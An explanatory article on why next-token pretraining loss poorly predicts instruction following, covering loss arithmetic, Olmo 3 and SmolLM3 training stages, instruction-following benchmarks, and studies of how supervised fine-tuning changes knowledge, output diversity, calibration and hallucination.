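# Why pretraining loss does not show how well a model follows instructions, and what supervised fine-tuning changes

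## How language models are pretrained, fine-tuned and scored

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a given text. In pretraining, developers train the network on trillions of words from web pages, papers and computer code. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is much shorter, they train it on requests paired with responses for it to imitate. The network is called a base model before SFT and a tuned model afterward. A base model can predict text very well and still be a poor assistant. For example, it may respond to a question with three more questions. The loss, which is the number developers watch during pretraining, is a poor indicator of this problem. Understanding why requires knowing what the loss measures, which text it is measured on at each stage, and how researchers judge whether a response did what the prompt asked.

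### Next-token loss

Language models read and produce tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. At each position in a text, the model outputs a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. To generate text, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding. Most chat products instead pick tokens at random, favoring the more probable ones.

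Scoring a model's predictions does not require it to generate text. Suppose the text "The sky is blue" splits into four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.02, 0.40 and 0.50, each conditional on the tokens before it. The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, which gives 2.30, 3.91, 0.92 and 0.69. The average, 1.96 nats per token, is the next-token loss, also called cross-entropy. Half of the total comes from "sky", which is hard to predict from "The" alone. The loss uses only the probability of the token that actually came next, so it doesn't depend on whether the model's second choice after "The sky is" was a sensible word like "clear" or an unrelated one like "carburettor".

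Loss is also commonly reported as perplexity or bits per byte. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 7.1, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among seven tokens. Losses per token are not comparable between models with different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), because longer tokens leave a model fewer but harder predictions. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the total penalty, in bits, by the length of the text in bytes. The example has a total penalty of 7.82 nats, or 11.3 bits, over 15 bytes, which makes 0.75 bits per byte. Similarly, a model with a loss of 2.2 nats per token, on text that averages 4 bytes per token, scores about 0.79 bits per byte.

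The lowest possible average loss is above zero because text is not fully predictable. Suppose that "The sky is" continues with "blue" half the time and "clear" the other half. The best possible predictor gives each word a probability of 0.5, and its average loss is 0.69 nats, which is the entropy of the distribution. A predictor that gives "blue" 0.9 and "clear" 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20 nats. The extra 0.51 nats is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the predicted one. Researchers also use KL divergence to measure how far apart two models' predictions are.

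Developers use loss partly because it shows progress before other measures do. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data, code and intermediate checkpoints are public. To choose among mixtures of pretraining data, the team trained small models, with one billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Models of that size often score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so the team measured bits per byte on the correct answers. They supplied each answer and recorded the probability the model assigned to it. This is a sensible way to compare data mixtures, but the model never has to produce its own response.

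### The stages of training

Pretraining loss, in what follows, means next-token loss on held-out text (text kept out of training) of the kind used in pretraining. Fine-tuning loss means next-token loss on the responses in the fine-tuning data. Between and after the two stages, current developers add several others. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, which answers directly without writing out a chain of reasoning first, went through these:

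| Stage | Training material | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code and other natural text | 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | The best pretraining text, plus mathematics, code, question answering and instruction data | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with mid-training data | 50 billion tokens |
| SFT with reasoning | Prompts with responses that include written-out reasoning | 45 billion tokens |
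| SFT for direct answers | 2.15 million prompts with responses | 3.4 billion tokens |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of responses to one prompt, a better and a worse | 260,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts for which the model writes its own responses | A pool of 172,000 prompts |

The two SFT stages together use about 0.8% as many tokens as the training before them, and the direct-answer stage alone uses less than 0.06%. Ettinger and colleagues ran the reasoning stage first because, in a test on an intermediate version, doing so raised the direct-answer model's average score from 44.5 to 47.8.

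The last two stages use different objectives. Preference tuning, done here with direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Both probabilities are measured relative to the model at the start of the stage. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several responses to a prompt. A program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because a finished chat model has gone through these stages as well as SFT, comparing it with its base model does not isolate the effect of SFT.

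Other developers' recipes follow the same outline with different proportions. Hugging Face pretrained *SmolLM3* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11.2 trillion tokens. It then trained the model on 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text it could handle, and on 35 billion tokens of reasoning data, repeated four times. SFT used 1.8 billion tokens, also repeated four times, for about 8 billion in all, and a variant of DPO followed.

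Both recipes make the distinction between base and tuned models less clear. SmolLM3's final phase of pretraining included instruction and reasoning datasets, and the Olmo team added instruction data and reasoning traces to mid-training to prepare the model for later stages. A 2025 base model has therefore been trained on many questions followed by answers, while older base models were trained only on those that happened to be on the web. This difference in training data is one of the first things to check when two studies disagree about what base models can do.

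### What changes in supervised fine-tuning

An SFT example starts as a prompt and a response. The documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used training tool, gives a minimal example with the question "What color is the sky?" and the response "It is blue." Before training, the software joins the two into a single sequence using a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where each turn begins and ends. In a typical template, the sequence consists of a start marker, the word "user", the question, an end marker, another start marker, the word "assistant", the response and a final end marker. The network processes all of this as one run of tokens, the same kind of input as a paragraph from an encyclopedia.

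The loss mask then determines which of those tokens count. The model receives the whole sequence and predicts every next token as before, but the software ignores its predictions for the question and for the markers around it. Only the tokens of "It is blue." contribute to the loss, usually together with the end marker after them, since a model that never learns to produce that marker does not know when to stop. In symbols, with m = 1 for a token that counts and m = 0 for one that does not:

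loss = − (1 / number of counted tokens) × Σ mₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Setting every m to 1 gives the pretraining loss, so the objective has the same form in both stages. The stages differ in the text they use and in which tokens count towards the loss. The masked question still affects the loss, because the probability of each counted token is conditional on it. Fine-tuning therefore trains the model to produce the response given the question, but does not directly train it to produce such questions.

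Developers differ in which tokens they include when they average the fine-tuning loss, which makes published losses hard to compare. For conversations with several turns, a textbook chapter from the publisher Manning describes two options: count only the final assistant turn, or count every assistant turn and mask the user turns. SmolLM3's developers masked both the user turns and the results returned by external tools. Hugging Face's software masks the prompt by default if the dataset stores prompts and responses separately, but for data stored as whole conversations, developers have to turn on a setting that restricts the loss to assistant turns. The post *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data* says that training on the full transcript is by far the most common mistake its author sees in empirical alignment research.

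The Olmo team also used a mask when measuring how well a base model predicted real conversations, because they did not want to reward it for predicting the style of chat responses. They lightly fine-tuned a small model on about 5% of the conversations and found the tokens whose probability rose by more than a set threshold. They left those tokens and the user's turns out of the score so that the score would reflect the substance of the responses. They chose the threshold by inspection, so the split between style and substance is only approximate.

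### How researchers measure instruction following

Low loss on responses does not guarantee good responses. The documentation for Hugging Face's trainer unintentionally gives an example. To show that a small model can follow instructions after SFT, it prints the model's reply to the prompt "What is the capital of France? Answer in one word." The model answered correctly, but in a six-word sentence. Whether that counts as success depends on which of the three main kinds of measure is used.

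In the oldest scoring method, human preference, raters read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, or grade each one. This comes closest to measuring what developers want to know. But as Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, it is slow and expensive, and the result depends on who the raters were, so another team can seldom reproduce it.

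AlpacaEval replaces the raters with a judge model. For each prompt in a fixed set, a strong language model compares the tested model's response with a reference response, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Judge models have a well-documented bias toward longer responses. In preference data that the Olmo team built with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the winning response was at least 538 tokens longer than the losing one in a fifth of the pairs. AlpacaEval's second version adjusts its scores for length, but Ettinger and colleagues still list over-optimized style among its drawbacks and say they dislike the style of the models that score highest on it.

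Zhou and colleagues took a third approach with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a simple program can check. Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of instruction, such as writing at least a given number of words, using no commas, or putting the entire output in JSON format. Scores give either the share of instructions followed or the share of prompts for which the response follows every instruction. Exact checking can fail a response that did what was asked. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with a certain phrase, and the model puts the phrase in bold, the formatting asterisks make a naive check fail. The loose score therefore also checks each response with the asterisks, the first line or the last line removed, in every combination, and accepts it if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. This allows some false passes, such as a response that meets its word limit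 only after a line is removed. In November 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

IFEval's main weakness is that it covers so little. One of its sample prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so a short response with the wrong name would pass. Developers can also train models for the specific types of instruction it tests. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct scores 88.8 on IFEval but 39.7 on IFBench, a later benchmark of the same kind that the Olmo team kept out of development. Some of that gap may be because IFBench is harder, since every model in the team's comparison scores far lower on it. Later benchmarks nonetheless followed IFEval's approach, and a recent one, *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), still cites the cost and poor reproducibility of human raters and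 judge models as the reason for automatic checks.

These measures can move independently, as the Olmo team's experiments with SFT data show. The team started from a mix of 100,000 examples and added one kind of data at a time. Examples with checkable instructions raised the IFEval score from 61.7 to 74.1 but barely changed AlpacaEval, at 5.5 compared with 5.8. Adding WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, raised AlpacaEval to 19.2 and lowered IFEval slightly, to 59.7. Preference tuning nearly doubled the final 7B model's AlpacaEval score, from 21.8 to 43.3, while IFEval stayed almost unchanged at 82. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* (2026), methods that select a small, high-quality part of an SFT dataset improved scores on knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset did better on IFEval. "Instruction-following quality" therefore covers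 several loosely related quantities, and anyone claiming that loss does or does not track it needs to specify the measure.

### What a base model does with a bare request

All of these measures require the model to attempt a response, which base models often fail to do. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models given a plain request tend to repeat the question, make up further questions, add related context, or give answers that people find incoherent or unhelpful. A chat template does not necessarily help, because the model may have rarely seen its markers in training. The Olmo team left most such formatting out of mid-training, and found that plain-text prompts worked much better than standard chat templates when they began reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

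These habits make sense as continuations of a page. "What is the capital of France?" could be the first line of a geography quiz, where the next line is likely to be "What is the capital of Germany?" It could also be the title of a forum post, where the poster goes on to explain why they want to know. On a page of frequently asked questions, the answer would come next, and a base model that treated the line as part of such a page would supply it. The question alone doesn't show which kind of page it comes from, so even a perfect predictor of web text couldn't be certain what comes next.

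## Tests of the same model before and after fine-tuning

SFT reduces that uncertainty by training the model on text in which an answer always follows the request. The most direct way to find out what else SFT changes is to give a base model and its tuned version the same tests. Tuned models do what the prompt asks far more often, but they gain much less in knowledge. Their output is also less varied, their confidence is less reliable, and with some training data they give more false answers.

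### InstructGPT

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tuned GPT-3 models of three sizes and paid raters to compare how the models responded to customers' prompts. The raters preferred the responses of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, a version of InstructGPT, to those of the untuned model with 175 billion, even though the larger model was much better at predicting text.

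However, the small model had been through more than SFT, so the famous result reflects the whole training process. Contractors first wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts, which the team used for SFT. The contractors then ranked alternative responses to 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with some pretraining text mixed in, to train the model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

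The study also tested a model trained with SFT alone. Raters ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt containing examples, then the SFT model, and then the models with reinforcement learning. At the largest size, raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to the prompted version 71% of the time, so a good prompt closed part of the gap without any training. Most of the test prompts came from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

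The effect of SFT depended on the data. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples each, one from FLAN and the other from T0, which are collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions. Raters scored both models about the same as prompted GPT-3 and lower than the model fine-tuned on the much smaller set of contractors' responses. FLAN and T0 consist largely of classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

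### A small model before and after one epoch

A recent pair of models isolates the effect of SFT better, because neither had preference tuning or reinforcement learning. In August 2026 Julian Minder, of the Anthropic Fellows program, published test results on Hugging Face for a 973-million-parameter model built with a modified version of nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source training code. Minder pretrained the model on 7.35 billion tokens of English web text, then ran SFT for one pass through 789,759 conversations, or about 488 million tokens.

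| Test | Base | After SFT | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy (school science, multiple choice) | 25.08% | 62.33% | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder questions of the same kind) | 22.78% | 49.66% | 25% |
| MMLU (57 subjects, multiple choice) | 22.99% | 37.16% | 25% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.00% | 0.76% | 0% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.00% | 2.44% | 0% |
| Mean accuracy above chance | −0.0111 | 0.2041 | 0 |

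Minder warns against reading this table as evidence that SFT taught the model school science. The test software wraps every question in the chat template, and the base model had never seen the template's markers, so it scored at chance regardless of what it knew. On CORE, a set of plain-text tests for base models, the base model scored 0.2485, close to the 0.2565 of GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest model of 2019.

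Minder concludes that the gain mostly measures format-following, plus some knowledge from quiz data in the SFT mixture. The quiz data, 99,842 multiple-choice questions each included three times, made up 38% of the conversations. The mixture also contained 7,473 GSM8K training problems, each included four times. This practice in the format did not make up for the model's weak arithmetic, and after tuning it solved only about ten of the 1,319 test problems.

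The table doesn't include the base model's score on the same questions in plain text. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and tuned versions this way on MMLU for six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. With identical plain-text prompts, the tuned versions were 3.7 percentage points more accurate on average, compared with 14 points for the nanochat pair. Applying the chat template to the tuned versions added another 1.1 points. These models are larger than Minder's and had further training after SFT, so the comparison is loose, but it supports the explanation that most of the 14 points came from the template.

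### How raters mistake style for ability

Human ratings can exaggerate what SFT adds. In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's responses and reported that the resulting models nearly matched ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested this by using SFT alone to train models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

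Results were very different on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions, fine-tuning on broad imitation data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. Adding more imitation data did not help, but starting from a larger base model did.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT responded with a list, the untuned LLaMA model did the same 13% of the time. After fine-tuning on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second response from ChatGPT itself. The share of responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did. The content was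 completely wrong, but a rater who doesn't know the subject is unlikely to notice.

The models probably lost less knowledge than their fall on Natural Questions suggests. The benchmark requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so a chatty response can fail even if it contains the right fact. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the scores fell because the conversational training data didn't match the benchmark. When they instead fine-tuned on about 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs resembling the test, the scores rose to 22 and 27.

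*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of mathematics and multi-step questions. A hundred examples were enough to improve style and formatting, and the responses looked like competent solutions but were still wrong. With more examples, reasoning kept improving. These results confirm that a quick look at the responses is misleading, but they also count against the idea that SFT can teach only style. How much SFT improves an ability depends on how much of the data exercises it. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a minimal SFT stage taught a model with one billion parameters the structure of a response, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

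Length misleads raters too. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models to predict which of two responses people preferred. The models quickly learned to predict correctly when people chose the longer response. When people chose the shorter one, the models' accuracy started at 57%, barely better than guessing.

Replacing people with judge models does not solve the problem, and tuning can make the judges worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, judge short stories at each stage of their training. Training made the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order of the two stories. When asked which text was "more creative", Zephyr's SFT model chose a word-scrambled copy of a story over the original 87% of the time. Its base model passed this check, and the models passed at every stage when asked which text was "better".

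### Less varied output

Tuned models also give more similar responses when run repeatedly on the same prompt. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 with versions of it tuned by the open Tulu 3 recipe (SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning). When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favored 7, though the SFT-only version did so least. When asked for ten random numbers in a row, they usually repeated none, whereas the base model's sequences most often contained three repeats, as truly random sequences do.

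The study also used games in which being predictable is costly. In rock-paper-scissors and in a hiding game, the opponent was a program that could read the model's probabilities and always countered its likeliest move. Each model played 500 games of ten rounds. The scores below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

| Game and model size | Random play | Base | SFT | SFT and DPO | Full recipe |
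| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | 0 | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | 0 | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 |
| Hide and seek, 8B | 71.4 | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 |
| Hide and seek, 70B | 71.4 | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 |

SFT accounts for more than half of the total drop in the hiding game but only about a fifth to a third of it in rock-paper-scissors. DPO accounts for most of the rest. West and Potts also held small poetry contests. Human judges always found the base model's poems the most original but never the most pleasant. All the tuned models in these contests had been through a full tuning recipe, not just SFT.

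Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of output diversity at each stage of training in the Olmo 3 models. They generated 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. In the models that write out their reasoning, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity, DPO removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning restored 4%. In the models that answer directly, diversity was 38% below the base model's after SFT, then DPO removed another 23% and reinforcement learning another 5%. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity.

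Direct-answer SFT started from the reasoning line's SFT model, which had already lost 62% of its diversity. This second round of SFT therefore increased diversity, bringing the total loss down to 38%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the data explains the difference, since the reasoning examples came from only two teacher models and the direct-answer examples came from a wider range of sources. If they are right, SFT narrows a model's output roughly to the range of its training responses.

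Results for the older OLMo-2 models at the stages after SFT depend partly on the measure. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that the diversity of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses fell at SFT, again at DPO and again at reinforcement learning. Nik Khah and Bahreini instead measured how predictable Zephyr's and OLMo-2's stories were to a base model from the other family, using next-token loss, which is lower for more predictable text. SFT reduced this loss from 2.105 to 1.581 nats per token (24.9%) for Zephyr's stories and by 9.2% for OLMo-2's. Later stages did not lower it further.

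Some of the lost variety is harmless because it consisted of different mistakes that the model no longer makes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 83% of the drop in variety remained on IFEval but 38% on a test of short Python programs. In creative writing, the final models' stories were much more alike than the base model's, yet a judge model chose them more than 97% of the time.

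SFT does not always lower the entropy of a model's next-token distributions. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report an entropy of 0.15 for their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 0.31 after ordinary SFT on 46,000 mathematics problems, although they also describe a collapse in entropy as SFT proceeds. The base model may have started so low because it was already specialized in mathematics.

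### Less reliable confidence

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it assigns a probability of 80% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by probability and averages the gap between probability and accuracy across groups. If 65% of the answers in the 80% group are correct, that group's gap is 15 percentage points.

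In the MMLU comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the average error was 6.2 points for the six base models and 19.3 for their tuned versions with the same plain-text prompts. Using the chat template raised the tuned models' error to 22.0. The increase varied widely between models. Without the template, the error rose from 5.7 to 8.0 points for the largest Llama model and from 6.2 to 38.4 for the smallest Gemma. The researchers also found that tuned models gave an answer a higher probability of being correct when it appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's. These figures, too, include the effects of later training.

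SFT alone can worsen calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral base models on a Tulu 3 SFT dataset and found significantly worse calibration on MMLU. As part of a remedy, they tested label smoothing, which changes the loss so that the model is trained to leave a small share of probability for the rest of the vocabulary instead of putting all of it on the recorded token. This reduced the calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy, though it helped much less in the smaller Llama 3 models.

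The ordinary loss can't be the only cause of poor calibration after fine-tuning, since pretraining uses the same loss and produces well-calibrated models. Huang and colleagues point to the mismatch between SFT data and the test questions, and to evidence that fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations less diverse.

The size and even the direction of the effect depend on how one measures confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 measures across six models and three datasets before and after SFT. Some measures worked best early in training and others later, and one more epoch could lower a measure's score by as much as 0.29. Developers may not notice such changes because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) observes. A model that always guesses therefore scores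 at least as well as one that admits uncertainty.

### Invented and forgotten facts

Post-training can make models more faithful to the text in a prompt. In tasks such as summarization, where the response should use only information from the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's. But SFT can worsen a model's answers to questions it has to answer from memory if the training examples contain facts the base model never learned.

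In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They first asked the model each question many times, using ten prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even with random sampling. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the tuned models on separate questions.

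The models learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones, and accuracy on the test questions fell as they did so. A simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

Both quantities are fractions of the whole dataset. If half the examples are known, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% for a model that has learned only those examples, and 36.4% once it has also learned the other half.

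Stopping early avoids most of this. After five to ten epochs, when accuracy on a development set peaked, the models had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing those examples from the data made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the damage was severe. On facts that the base model had reliably answered correctly, a model tuned only on unknown facts still scored 95.6% at the early stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 epochs. A model tuned for just as long on facts the base model sometimes got right scored 97.5%, so the length of training alone did not cause the drop. Chat models typically get far fewer than 50 epochs of SFT, so the worst of these figures show the risk of overtraining more than the effect of normal practice.

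One possible mechanism is that the model starts giving newly learned answers to the wrong questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes earlier work which found that learning a new fact makes the answer's tokens more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Learning new facts during fine-tuning can also make a model forget old ones. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new ones. Within a few hundred steps, its recall of the original people collapsed, before it had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning on people it already knew caused no such collapse. The model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on, stayed stable, so the researchers suspect that the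 new facts overwrote associations stored in other layers. Because the model was tiny and the text was not chat data, the speed of the collapse may not carry over to ordinary SFT.

Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the model recover what it had lost but did not prevent the initial drop. Ouyang and colleagues used a similar remedy at a later stage, reinforcement learning, during which their models got worse at reading comprehension, choosing sensible endings for short passages and translating French into English. Adding updates on pretraining text greatly reduced these declines without lowering the raters' scores.

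## What the mathematics of next-token loss leaves out

Some of the changes SFT makes to a model's behavior hardly affect its average loss on ordinary text, and others raise it. This is because of how the loss is defined, which text it is averaged over, and the fact that the model never continues from its own output while being scored.

### Entropy plus divergence

Take one context, such as a question at the end of a web page. Let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next in text of that kind, and q(x) the probability that the model assigns. The average loss in that context splits into two parts:

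−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The first part on the right is the entropy of the text, and the second is the KL divergence from the text to the model. Averaging over all the contexts in a corpus gives:

loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence from the text to the model

The divergence, −Σ p ln(q/p), is never negative. Since ln z is at most z − 1 for any positive z, Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ (q − p), which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when the model's distribution matches the text's. The entropy is a property of the text and not of the model, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes, so training can reduce only the divergence. Nobody knows p for real text, so researchers have to estimate how much of the loss is entropy and how much is divergence. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*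 (2020) did so by fitting a curve to the loss as computing power grew. It used the level at which the curve flattened out to estimate the entropy, and the rest of the loss to estimate the divergence.

Neither part of the loss depends on whether a continuation is useful. Suppose a certain bare question on the web is followed by an answer 30% of the time and by something else, such as another question, 70% of the time. A perfect predictor, sampled at random, would answer 30% of the time. Better pretraining brings a model closer to 30%, even if it previously answered more often.

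A model that nearly always answers must therefore predict this text worse. If it gives answers a total probability of 0.99, its average loss on the choice between answering and not answering is 3.23 nats, compared with 0.61 for the perfect predictor. The difference of 2.62 nats is a minimum, because the model can also predict the exact wording less well.

This conflict arises only if the model treats a user's request and a question on a web page as the same context. A chat template distinguishes them with markers that hardly ever occur in web text, so a model could in principle always answer after the markers and still predict web pages as well as before. In practice, tuned models do get worse at predicting human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with their instruction-tuned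 versions on Wikipedia passages, short stories and programming solutions. The tuned versions had higher loss on this human-written text. They had also been through further training after SFT, so SFT may account for only part of the increase.

### How often the web answers

The argument so far assumes that web pages often leave questions unanswered, yet the web is also full of help forums and manuals. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, provide a way to check. They sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats, using small classifiers trained to imitate the labels of a large Llama model. These are the three largest formats and the ones most likely to contain answers:

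| Format | Share of corpus |
| --- | --- |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% |
| News articles | 9.0% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% |
| Customer support | 0.8% |
| Documentation | 0.6% |
| Frequently asked questions | 0.4% |

Question-and-answer pages make up only 1.2% of the corpus. Adding tutorials, support pages and documentation brings the total to 6.2%, although recipes and manuals seldom open with a request. The classifiers matched the large model's labels on about 92% of its high-confidence pages, so the smallest shares are approximate.

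The web still has many answers in absolute terms, though. In this corpus, 1.2% is 2.4 billion tokens, not far below the 3.4 billion in Olmo 3's direct-answer SFT stage. The corpora for large models are many times bigger than this one. *CCQA* (2021) extracted about 130 million question-answer pairs, 55 million of them unique, from a year of snapshots by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *MFAQ* (2021) found 155 million pairs on 24 million pages of frequently asked questions in many languages. Both projects counted only pages whose owners had tagged the questions for search engines, so the true numbers are higher.

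A base model has therefore been trained on many answers, even though they are a small share of the text. The 30% example depends on how often an answer follows a bare question, which the share of pages in each format does not measure. Examples in a prompt can supply the context that a bare question lacks, which helps explain why they improved plain GPT-3 so much in the InstructGPT study.

Wettig and colleagues' training runs also show that a model that predicts web text better does not always answer questions better. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on about 29 billion tokens each, choosing the text in different ways, and measured perplexity on held-out pages from the unfiltered corpus.

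| Training text | Perplexity on unfiltered web text | Average score on nine tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered sample | 12.1 | 51.6 |
| Pages rated as educational | 14.7 | 54.2 |
| Pages resembling a set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations | 14.0 | 55.1 |

The filtered models predicted web text worse, by 0.19 and 0.15 nats per token, but scored higher on the tests. The filter based on GPT-4 conversations more than tripled the share of question-and-answer forums. But the test questions had set answers and each prompt included five worked examples, so the tests measured what the models knew and could work out, not whether they would answer an ordinary request.

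### Why large changes in behavior barely move the average

Even when a model does get better at predicting answers, the average can hide it. If a share f of the tokens lies in answers to requests, then:

average loss = f × (loss on answers) + (1 − f) × (loss on everything else)

Suppose that f is one in 1,000, and that one model predicts answers one nat per token better than another. It then gives the tokens of those answers about 2.7 times as much probability on average, but this lowers its overall loss by only 0.001 nats. For a model with a loss of 2.2 nats, that is less than 0.05%, and a slightly better fit to product pages could easily outweigh it. This is one reason pretrained models with equal loss may respond differently to fine-tuning.

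The same thing happens within a single response. Suppose a response is 200 tokens long and its first token decides whether it answers the request at all. If tuning raises the probability of that token from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss on it falls by ln 9, or 2.20 nats. Averaged over 200 tokens, the loss falls by only about 0.011 nats per token, but someone sampling from the model now gets an answer nine times out of ten instead of one time in ten.

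With greedy decoding, an even smaller change is enough. If the probability of an answer's first token rises from 0.45 to 0.55 and that of the only likely alternative falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the model switches from never answering to always answering, while the loss on the answer falls by 0.001 nats per token.

A fall of 0.011 nats can also make no difference that a user would notice. If a model raised the probability of every token in the answer from 0.500 to 0.5055, its loss would fall by that amount, but its responses would look the same as before. The loss mask used in SFT leaves only response tokens in the average, which removes the first kind of dilution but not the second. The token-by-token comparisons below measure how far real tuning concentrates its changes on a few tokens.

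A model can have a lower loss than another and still pick the right token less often. Suppose that two models each choose between two possible next tokens. One is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.6, so its average loss is 0.59 nats. The other is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99. Its average loss is higher, at 0.70 nats, because the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this trade-off in general and finds that a more confident model achieves lower perplexity only if its accuracy also rises enough.

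They also prove that, under a technical condition, if a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong despite having very low perplexity on it. The proof does not show that users are likely to come across such sequences.

### Scoring given text and generating new text

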